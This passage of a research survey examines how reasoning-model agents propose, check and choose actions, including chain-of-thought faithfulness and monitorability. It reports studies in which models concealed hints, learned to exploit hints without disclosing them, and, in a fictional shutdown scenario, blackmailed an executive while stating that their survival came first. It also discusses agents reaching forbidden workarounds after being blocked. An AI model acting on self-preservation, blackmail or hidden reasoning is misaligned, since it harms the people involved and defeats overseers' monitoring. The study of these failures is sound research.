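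Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new problems, with a generous limit of 32,000 tokens. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters, including ProRL, fell behind their base model. ProRL was 11.4 points ahead at one attempt but 2.1 points behind at 128. For the two models with 7 billion parameters, the data did not support a loss.

Training helped with hard problems on average, but the trained models became locked onto one repeated wrong answer for 2–3% of the problems that the base model could solve. The base model had solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. Even when Yang started the trained models with up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, they failed most of the locked problems. This is an extreme form of the early-commitment problem, because training has made one wrong route so likely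 that further attempts hardly help.

Experiments suggest that training adds some solutions and loses others at the same time. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, pass@1 on two harder test sets barely changed (37.3% to 37.7%), while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

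Most of the training in that experiment went to problems that the model had already solved at least once in eight attempts, where pass@256 had no room to rise. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult test sets. Their method gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so a group in which every answer is wrong still trains the model toward different answers.

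Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found a similar split by difficulty. Training a 3-billion-parameter model on a full set of mathematics problems lowered pass@128 on all three tests, including by 5 points on Minerva. Training on only the hard problems raised it slightly on two of the three. When they trained on the hard problems for four times as long, the model kept learning to solve problems that the base model couldn't, but it forgot how to solve easier ones and its overall score fell. This could reconcile the two sides, because a model has little to forget on unfamiliar tasks, so long training improves its score there.

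Studies differ on whether models gain or lose more correct solutions during training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that models lost correct solutions to more questions than they gained. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through training on school arithmetic problems. The share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.9%.

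A little outside help makes a much larger difference. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning changed their average pass@256 by −0.5 points. They then added three rounds in which a stronger model wrote solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model being trained could solve, followed by more reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 to 9.8 points above the base models'. A few demonstrations evidently made new kinds of solution available, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen.

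Reinforcement learning therefore seems able to teach a model something new, but experiments on several small models still support the claim that ordinary training often loses some rare solutions. These experiments use models of at most 32 billion parameters and mostly mathematics, so they provide little evidence about how much the far larger training runs at leading companies expand what a model can do. The same mechanism could remove an agent's sensible options as well as its mistaken ones. If training rewards finished tasks but seldom rewards asking the file's owner a question, asking may become too rare to appear in a short deliberation.

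### Faults in the search

The inclusion formula assumes that every proposal is a fresh chance to find something. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025), Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli argue that reasoning models wander through the space of solutions instead of covering it systematically. They describe invalid steps, repeated exploration and conclusions that don't follow from the work. Wandering can work on small problems, but performance drops sharply as problems grow. In the earlier example, if half of the 100 proposals repeat options the model has already rejected, only 50 are left to find the rare one, and the chance of finding it falls from 87% to 64%.

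A model can also come up with the right idea and leave it too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, call this underthinking. They found that models like o1 often switched between lines of thought without pursuing promising ones far enough, especially on hard mathematics problems. Discouraging these switches while the model was writing improved accuracy without retraining. The backtracking that reinforcement learning strengthens therefore helps only at the right moments. If a model follows up only one in four mentions of an option, the effective value of p drops from 0.02 to 0.005, and the model has a 39% chance of following up that option at least once in 100 proposals.

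Instead of backtracking, a model can start again. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared models that searched in one long chain with models that made many separate attempts, using the same amount of computation. Separate attempts did better on Countdown, the number puzzle from the previous section, and the single chain did better on Sudoku. Separate attempts don't inherit each other's mistakes, though they can't learn from each other either. The researchers found that training on fixed records of search could leave a model stuck with a poor strategy, and that making it write out every step could make it less likely to work some of them out without writing them down. Reinforcement learning then improved the backtracking models considerably and the others much less, so a comparison made before that training can understate what a single chain can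 do.

An agent can have a record of its search and still not use it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, put agents in a grid maze where fog hid every cell until the agent came within three cells of it. The agents could see the full history of their moves. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, still went back and forth unnecessarily, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already uncovered. Its chain of thought dealt almost entirely with the next step from its current position and almost never with its past moves. Neither raising the reasoning setting nor giving the model a copy of its earlier reasoning fixed this. The larger GPT-OSS-120B rarely mentioned backtracking, and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a leading model in late 2025, made the same mistakes except walking into walls.

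These trials were preliminary, the researchers give no failure rates, and newer models may do better. The failure is still informative because GPT-OSS-20B handled the same kind of grid well when it could see everything, with 97% of its moves optimal on the smallest grids. The researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code doesn't carry over to exploring a maze. Reinforcement learning did teach a model to leave dead ends efficiently in Wei and Kim's idealized maze, but that model was trained on the maze itself.

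In the visible grids, Arghal and colleagues also found that a useless object could attract the agent. When they left a key in a maze with no door, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. When two paths to the goal were equally short and one held a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. The researchers guess that the model had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress. If so, picking up the key came up as an option because it is usually valuable, although it had no value here.

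### How options come to mind in people

People seem to generate options in a similar way. Someone deciding what to cook for dinner considers a few dishes rather than every possible one. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research on this in *How We Know What Not To Think* and concluded that, by default, people consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in nine experiments, reported in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation*. They found that people first think of a few options that have worked well in the past, even when that past success is irrelevant to the present choice. People then deliberate among those options using values that fit the situation. In this report's terms, an amortized process supplies the options and something closer to direct optimization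 chooses among them. This saves a great deal of effort, but even careful deliberation can't choose an option that never came to mind.

Morality also affects the first stage. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (2017), Phillips and Cushman asked people whether various actions were possible. People who had to answer quickly were more likely to call immoral actions impossible than people who had time to reflect. Immoral actions thus tend to be missing from the default set of options, so a person with a locked file may never think of using someone else's password.

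A reasoning model has a comparable filter only if its training made such options unlikely, and rewarding success alone does not encourage this. The filter also becomes less effective as the model deliberates longer. If training cuts the probability of a forbidden workaround to one in a thousand per proposal, 5 independent proposals will include it about 0.5% of the time. An agent that keeps looking for options after it is blocked might make 2,000 such proposals, which raises the chance to 86%.

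## How the options are judged and one is chosen

An agent that keeps looking for ways to change the locked file will probably propose some bad ones, so how it judges its options matters a lot. Unless it runs a test, it judges them only by generating more text with the same network that proposed them.

### What evaluation looks like in a chain of thought

The simplest kind of comment checks an option against the task. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025), which sorts paragraphs of reasoning by function, counts a paragraph as verification if it rechecks a calculation, puts a solution back into the original problem or argues that the result must be right. Stating the answer doesn't count. The agent was verifying in this sense when it rejected the option of saving a copy.

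Different checks catch different errors. According to *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), rebuilding the equation catches a missing operation, while going through the stated conditions one by one catches a forgotten discount. An ordinary program could do the first check for many mathematics problems, but only part of the second, because the conditions are in everyday language, such as "Update the date, but don't override a colleague's decision."

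A model can also simulate consequences by writing down what it expects each action to do. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes two language models that Alibaba's Qwen team trained specifically for this. Given a session's history and the next command, the model reasons in text and then writes the output it expects, such as an out-of-memory error from a script. Training on more than 10 million recorded interactions with terminals, websites, phones and other environments produced better predictions than leading general models made. Training an agent on prediction first also improved its performance on seven agent benchmarks. A chain of thought can therefore contain a useful world model, a way to predict what actions will do.

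Good predictions don't help an agent that ignores or misreads them. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the option of trying actions in a simulator first. In four interactive tasks, such as pushing boxes onto target squares, the simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate. Most models outside the GPT-5 family still did worse on average with it than without it. Across all the tasks, including questions about images, some models used simulation less than 1% of the time, and agents often misused the predictions they got.

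Reasoning models mostly express probability estimates as hedges. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) identifies several types of sentence in reasoning, including confirmations ("That seems right") and expressions of doubt ("not 100% certain"). A planner can compare 0.97 with 0.95, but it's hard to tell whether "should work" expresses more confidence than "probably fine". A model can write numbers instead, though these are also predicted text and may not match how often the model is right.

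Finally, an agent can test an option with a tool, for example by running a program and reading the error message, so the network does not have to judge the option entirely by itself.

### What an imperfect check achieves

Suppose 30% of a model's candidate answers are right, and a check passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The model keeps producing candidates until one passes. Out of 100 candidates, 27 right ones and 14 wrong ones would pass, so an accepted candidate is right about 66% (27/41) of the time. Since 41 in 100 pass, the model produces about 2.4 candidates on average to get one that passes.

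In general, let p be the share of candidates that are right, t the share of right ones that pass and f the share of wrong ones that pass. Then

share of accepted candidates that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

average number of candidates needed = 1 / (pt + (1 − p)f)

With p fixed at 30%, changing the checker gives these results:

| Right candidates that pass | Wrong candidates that pass | Accepted candidates that are right | Candidates needed |
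|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 89% | 3.3 |
| 100% | 20% | 68% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 20% | 66% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 50% | 44% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 1.1 |

Rejecting more wrong answers helps far more here than accepting the last few right ones, although it requires generating more candidates. In the last row, the check passes right and wrong answers equally often, so it doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. The quality of the candidates also matters. If only 5% of them are right, an answer accepted by the original checker is right just 19% of the time.

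Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call this improvement the verifier gain in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. It is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right, which is 36 percentage points in the original example. To test the measure, they paired each of 12 models as solver with each of the same 12 as checker and allowed the solver up to ten attempts per problem. The verifier gain predicted the actual improvements well, and the predictions became more accurate with more attempts.

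The calculation assumes that every new attempt has the same 30% chance of being right. If the model instead always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, its final accuracy stays at 30%, because on a problem it can't solve it keeps producing wrong answers until one passes the check. If the check never passes a wrong answer, the model never stops. Models that keep giving the same wrong answer are close to this case.

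### Why checking can be easier than proposing

Checking is useful only if a model is better at recognizing a right answer than at producing one. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap, and *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. A computational gap exists when finding a solution takes much more work than checking it, as with Sudoku. A factual gap is like the difference between remembering a name and picking it from a list. An aesthetic gap exists when a reader can recognize great prose but can't write it.

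For the locked file, how much easier checking is than choosing depends on what is being checked. Reading the file back easily confirms that the date has changed, but checking that the owner would approve takes about the same knowledge as choosing well in the first place.

Davidson and colleagues studied the gap between verifying facts and recalling them by training small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to verify the facts before they could recall them, and later training on other facts damaged verification less than recall. But when the researchers trained the models on a changed answer, they produced the new answer while accepting both answers as correct. So an agent that checks a plan against its memory of how software works might approve an outdated step. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash also verified some sparsely documented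 facts, such as old basketball scores, better than they could recall them.

The gap between generating and judging answers may also help explain why reinforcement learning works. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues that a simple scorer can be easier to learn from limited data than a good policy. Training against the scorer then narrows the search to policies that some simple scorer would rate best.

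In older models, the gap seemed to grow with scale. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found essentially no gap in the smallest models it tested, and under some checking methods the gap widened with training compute. The pattern is less clear in newer reasoning models. When Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, models gained least from checking their own answers, and more accurate models gained no more than weaker ones. Models gained most when a model from a different family checked their answers. Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic and mathematics than for questions that depend on specialist knowledge.

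This may be partly because reasoning models already check their work as they go, which would leave less for a separate check to find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

### Why a model misses its own errors

A model may propose changing the file's permissions because it assumes the lock is left over from a backup. If it still assumes this when it reviews the proposal, it will probably approve the change. In the worked example, a second check with the same error rates but independent mistakes would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 66% to 90%. If the second check always gave the same verdict as the first, the share would stay at 66%.

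*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in six open models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had produced them. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each model was as a checker and how convincing each model's errors were.

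Solving the question again without seeing the first answer didn't help much. In 79% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. If a second check in the worked example passed 79% of the wrong candidates and 90% of the right ones that survived the first, the share of accepted answers that are right would rise only to 69%.

Jin and colleagues got better results with a more specific test. A model identified a visible difference between its answer and a rival one, then looked for that feature without seeing either answer. In a first trial, the test caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the right ones.

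Medical images are a particularly hard case, since false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on general images. But Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's errors. Training for reasoning made the Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers but better at checking answers from other model families.

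### Whether review changes the answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined how often reasoning models change their answers. They ran eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, marked every point at which a chain of thought reached an answer, and counted everything after the first answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 points.

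These figures are consistent with reflection being useful. Most first answers were right, and a good check should confirm those. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B at its first detected answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so continuing had removed, on balance, about a fifth of the errors that an early stop would have left. A model can also reject many bad steps before it reaches any answer, and this method doesn't count those rejections.

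Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. Training mainly improved the models' first answers, whose accuracy rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the extra gain from reflection was only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection was most needed.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for checks made during reasoning. The researchers used GPT-5 to label the reasoning steps of four open models. Between 85% and 95% of the models' rechecks of intermediate results found nothing wrong. Skipping the kinds of recheck that had rarely found errors cut token use by up to 20% without reducing accuracy. The researchers didn't suppress changes of approach, which they considered crucial for correcting a solution.

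Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *FoE* that continuing to reason after a first solution can do harm. They compared the first complete solution in a chain of thought with the alternatives that followed, leaving out cases where both were right. On the 2025 AIME, a right first solution was followed by a wrong one in 13–19% of the remaining cases, while a wrong one was followed by a right one in only 4–7%. Kang and colleagues found a small net benefit from continuing, but they compared the first answer with the final one rather than with whole alternative solutions. Both groups found that further reasoning seldom corrects a wrong answer. Both 2026 studies used open models well behind today's leading ones.

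Jiang and colleagues also inserted a hint that there was an error, to see whether Qwen3-8B would fix it. During the first solution, it made a real correction 67% of the time. In later solutions it mostly made "fake corrections", changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic.

Failed attempts can also affect the reasoning that follows them. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) mapped the chains of thought of ten models as graphs and measured the share of steps in abandoned branches. Among chains for the same question, those with a smaller share of abandoned steps were more often right, and this share predicted success better than length did.

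To test whether failed branches were causing errors, Feng and colleagues took chains that had ended in wrong answers, cut them off just after a failed branch, and let the model continue with that branch either kept or deleted. Deleting the last failed branch raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 9.7% to 23.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 16.5% to 27.3%. Replacing the branch with a short summary helped somewhat less. Evidently, a rejected branch can still influence a model's reasoning after the model has written that it is backtracking.

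A mathematical model by Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, shows what useful review would have to do. After each failed attempt, a reflection flags one step as the mistake. Each possible step has a score, and a higher score makes the model more likely to take it:

new score = original score − η × (number of times the step has been flagged)

Each flag multiplies the step's relative weight by e^(−η). In one version of the model, the reflection flags the first wrong step with probability 0.9 and otherwise flags the last correct one. The best η is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so each flag divides the step's relative weight by 9.

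Flagging an early mistake also makes everything that follows from it less likely. If reflection finds the first wrong step often enough, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, while for independent attempts it can grow exponentially. If reflection flags only late steps until it has eliminated them all, the chance of a correct first step doesn't change during the first 2^(n/2) attempts at an n-step problem, or about a million attempts for 40 steps. Wolf and colleagues also prove that mistakenly approving a wrong step lowers the chance of success if the approval makes the step more likely. Approval is by far the most common result of review in real chains of thought.

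The good result assumes that the model never resumes from a step it has flagged. Real models sometimes do, and the researchers found that these loops accounted for many failures. Training may help. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports that training models on their own successful critiques, then rewarding useful reflection, improved accuracy and self-correction, though models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little. Kang and colleagues found that just adding more examples of corrected mistakes to the training data did not help.

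### Feedback from tools

Most of this evidence comes from models that had only their own text. Agents can often do better by running a program or opening a file. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) cites earlier findings that models often fail to correct their reasoning without outside signals, mainly because they can't find the error. A failing test shows that something is wrong even if the model confidently predicted that its program would work. In the worked example, if a test passes 99% of correct candidates and 5% of incorrect ones, 89% of the candidates it accepts are correct.

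This is a strong reply to the studies of self-review, at least for tasks with good tests. But a test can miss relevant facts. After the agent changes the permissions and saves the file, reading it back will confirm the new date, but it won't show whether a colleague wanted the file left alone. The agent also gets this feedback only after acting, which is too late if it has deleted the only copy. It could try the change on a duplicate first, although the agents Qian and colleagues tested made little use of such trials. When an agent chooses its own test and interprets the result, its mistaken assumptions can affect both steps.

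### Comparison with tree search

Tree search keeps its evaluations outside the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how Monte Carlo tree search works when the moves are steps of reasoning. To estimate the value of a partial solution, the program completes it many times and records how often the answer is right. If 3 of 10 completions succeed, the value is 0.3. The program chooses which step to explore next by the highest value of

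Q(s, a) + c × π(a|s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value found after taking step a from state s, π is the probability the language model assigns to the step, and c sets how much the program explores. N(s) is the number of times the program has visited the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times it has tried the step. Suppose c is 1 and the program has visited a state 100 times. If it has tried one step 80 times, with Q = 0.6 and π = 0.7, that step scores 0.69. If it has tried another 5 times, with Q = 0.5 and π = 0.2, that step scores 0.83, so the program tries the second step next. A chain of thought has no such counter, and a model may examine one option five times and another not at all.

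The program also needs a rule for combining results. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) recommends averaging when robustness matters and keeping the maximum when the reward is pass or fail. If three completions score 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.33 and the maximum is 1. The maximum makes sense if the success is certain, because the program can reuse that solution.

Written reasoning can contain something like a search tree. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructs trees from what models wrote while playing a game. The planning was short-sighted, but models that searched more won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also produced larger trees and won more at its high reasoning setting than at medium. The high setting gives the model more room for every kind of reasoning, so search may not explain the whole gain.

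| Component | Tree search | Textual deliberation | Status in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option list | All legal moves, or those a policy suggests, stored by the program | A few options, written one at a time | Present but incomplete |
| World model | The rules of the game or a simulator | Written predictions, sometimes replaced by real results from tools | Approximate |
| Value estimates | A number for each state, from trial completions or a trained network | Checks, hedges and occasional numbers | Approximate |
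| How values are combined | A fixed rule, such as the average or maximum, passed back up the tree | No fixed rule; earlier remarks and failed branches stay in the text and influence what follows | Absent as an explicit step |
| Stopping rule | A set limit on time or number of searches, or a solution that passes | A learned tendency to finish, with a limit on length | Approximate, and poorly matched to difficulty |
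| Selection rule | The most visited or highest-valued move | Usually an option the model has just endorsed, with nothing to enforce the match | Approximate |

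## Whether the written deliberation decides the action

The options and checks in a chain of thought are planning only if they affect what the agent does. Suppose the agent with the locked file lists four options, notes that a colleague may have locked the file on purpose, and writes to the owner. If the network's processing of the error message had already determined that the agent would write to the owner, the list did not affect the action, and the agent acted from training without comparing the options.

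The model might compute its choice through the written steps and be unable to reach it without them. The text might partly shape the choice, alongside influences that don't appear in it. Or the text might be a rationalization for an action that the model would have taken whatever it wrote.

To separate these possibilities, it helps to write the chance of action a in situation s as a sum over all the chains of thought c that the model might produce:

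π(a|s) = Σ π(c|s) × π(a|s, c)

If the chain of thought c is only a rationalization, the action probability π(a|s, c) is the same for every c. Suppose the agent writes to the owner in 90% of runs. In one version of the agent, the probability is 90% whatever the chain of thought contains. In another, 90% of the chains mention the colleague, and the agent writes to the owner after all of those and none of the others. Someone who examined the network before it wrote anything could predict the action equally well in both versions. But preventing any mention of the colleague would leave the rate at 90% in the first version and reduce it to zero in the second. Being able to predict the action early therefore doesn't prove that the text has no effect on it, and the most informative tests change the text to see whether the action changes.

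### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

The transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, runs each token through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use the results of lower layers, including those for earlier tokens, but not of higher ones. The model can return a result to the lower layers only by writing a token, which becomes input for the next run. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory.

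To measure how much a model can do without writing, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest sequence of operations, each depending on the one before, between readable tokens. Operations that happen side by side count once. For the largest model in Google's open Gemma 3 family, they calculated an upper bound of

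11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum length, the bound is 11,662 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to a single run, but writing 1,000 tokens lets the model chain 1,000 runs together, for up to about 11 million steps.

If widely believed conjectures in complexity theory are true, circuits with few sequential steps can't solve some planning problems in which actions have uncertain results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would have difficulty doing much planning in a single run.

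The argument applies only to tasks that need more sequential steps than one run provides. Eleven thousand elementary operations may be enough to compare four commands, and a model might write out the comparison anyway. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to think out loud from the necessity of it. Fewer tasks also require writing as models learn to do more without it.

Written tokens must also be the only way for results from later layers to get back to the first layer. A recurrent design passes internal results directly from one token to the next, so the longest possible chain of unwritten computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

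Finally, the tokens must keep roughly their ordinary meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect this by default because models first learn from human writing, but a model could in principle use words as a private code. Whether this condition holds can greatly change the measured depth. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises its text over several passes instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable.

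In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for when a model's tokens count as readable. The model must first have been trained to imitate material humans can understand, and its developers must not have added outputs that lack such meaning or altered the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. They deliberately left out whether reinforcement learning has made the text harder to read. By this measure, opaque serial depth has grown slowly in open models. Sheffield and colleagues also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

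Even when all these conditions hold, the argument shows only that some of the reasoning passes through the text. A model could write out the calculations for a plan while the goal behind the plan is represented only in its activations.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

One way to test a chain of thought is to introduce something that changes the model's answer and check whether the text mentions it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or fake metadata that contained the answer. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. For a more troubling group of hints, including one that came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorized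 access to the system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training Claude on harder problems made it disclose hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios its chains mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases. They often gave reasons for the wrong answer instead.

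These models are old now, but the experiments clearly showed that a chain of thought can leave out an important cause of the answer. They didn't show that the text had no effect on the answer, because a hint might influence the answer either directly or by changing what the model writes. Anthropic also acknowledged that the questions were easy enough that the models didn't need a chain of thought.

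In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They chose 40 questions on which a hint, a professor's supposed opinion, made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they took a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and gave its opening part to the same model with the hint removed from the question. The model gave the hinted answer more often when it received more of the chain, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence.

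The text had therefore carried the hint's influence into a run where the model never saw the hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint seems to have biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint.

They found something similar when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates. Its reasoning almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but the candidate's name changed which other remarks it made, and some of those affected the decision. On average, which kinds of sentence appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black female and White male names. This is a statistical estimate, and the link was significant for only five of the eight résumés, but it is consistent with a bias that affects decisions largely through the written reasoning without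 being stated there.

### Changing individual sentences

A more direct test replaces a sentence and lets the model continue. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for every sentence in 20 chains of thought on hard mathematics questions, using the same 14-billion-parameter model. At each sentence they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that began again from just before it. Among the second group, they used those in which the model had written something with a different meaning. They then compared the final answers:

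importance = Σ q(a) × log(q(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when the sentence stays, and q(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it. If the right answer comes up 80% of the time with the original sentence and 40% with the replacement, the importance is about 0.38. If replacing the sentence doesn't change these shares, the importance is 0.

Sentences in which the model planned, expressed doubt or backtracked changed the answers more than sentences in which it calculated. One question asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20, but the right answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The chance of a right answer fell over the next few sentences, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number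 to decimal and then to binary. That proposal largely decided the outcome, and the calculations mostly followed from it.

Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 did not reveal this effect, because the model had not yet done the conversion. Many experiments that track a model's answer by interrupting it share this weakness. Bogdan and colleagues chose questions that the model got right between 25% and 75% of the time, which left plenty of room for individual sentences to affect the answer.

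The same approach gives more mixed results when a model chooses an action. Macar and colleagues used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads in company emails that an executive will wipe it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. They took four models' chains of thought that had ended in blackmail. Models often restate an idea after it has been removed, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the chain.

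Statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove. Their importance scores were only about 0.001 to 0.003, on a scale where moving a two-way choice from 50% to 53% would score about 0.002. Sentences that formed the plan to blackmail the executive mattered more. A single chain of thought can therefore contain both a stated motive that looks like rationalization and a plan that helps bring about the action. Macar and colleagues caution that they measured only the text's effects, so self-preservation could still play a part inside the network.

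The wording of a replacement matters too. When the researchers inserted handwritten doubts or ethical objections, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated blackmail. A model may ignore or correct text that doesn't fit what it was writing, so experiments with handwritten edits probably underestimate the influence of a chain of thought.

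Some parts of a chain matter much less than others. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains short after each sentence, made the model answer, and looked for the sentence that raised its confidence most. On average, this "commitment boundary" was closer to the middle of the chain than to the end. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13–23% of the tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%.

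The researchers then changed numbers in the text GPT-OSS-20B wrote while solving competition mathematics problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. When they altered 50%, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because in the first case the model had to answer straight after the altered passage, with no later text where it could catch the errors. The researchers also left out chains in which reasoning hadn't helped, so the figures don't show how often it helps. The results still suggest that the model relied on the numbers it wrote early on, and that much of the later rechecking had little effect.

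### Following an agent's choice as it forms

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applied several of these methods to an agent. It tested one model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a 9-by-9 grid with walls, where the model had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. At every step, the model saw the whole grid, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down.

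The researchers estimated where the agent "believed" it was by training probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. They estimated how much it valued each position from the moves it chose, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. The belief-action gap compares the chosen move with the best one according to these estimates:

R = max over a of E[g(s, a)] − E[g(s, chosen move)]

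Here g(s, a) is the estimated value of the position that move a leads to from s, and E averages over the positions the agent might believe it is in. Suppose the probe assigns 80% probability to one cell, where moving up is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0, and 20% to another, where the values are reversed. Moving up is then worth 0.8 on average and moving left 0.2, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

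Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 after it reasoned. Its moves became more consistent with its estimated beliefs and values, although its position was harder to read with the probes afterwards. These numbers are rough because the value estimates predicted only 29% of unseen moves before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves.

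The timing results are clearer. In 1,276 decisions, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points and recorded each move's probability. The probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The leading move changed six times on average before settling, typically 49% of the way through. It nearly always settled before a choice was stated in the text, by a median of 523 tokens.

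The first half of the text strongly influenced the model's move, although the second half may have rationalized a decision already made. Okcu and colleagues combined the grid from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. The model gave a 60–67% probability to the move from the transplanted reasoning and 13–17% to the move it had originally made in that grid. Even the first tenth of the transplanted reasoning was enough to produce this effect.

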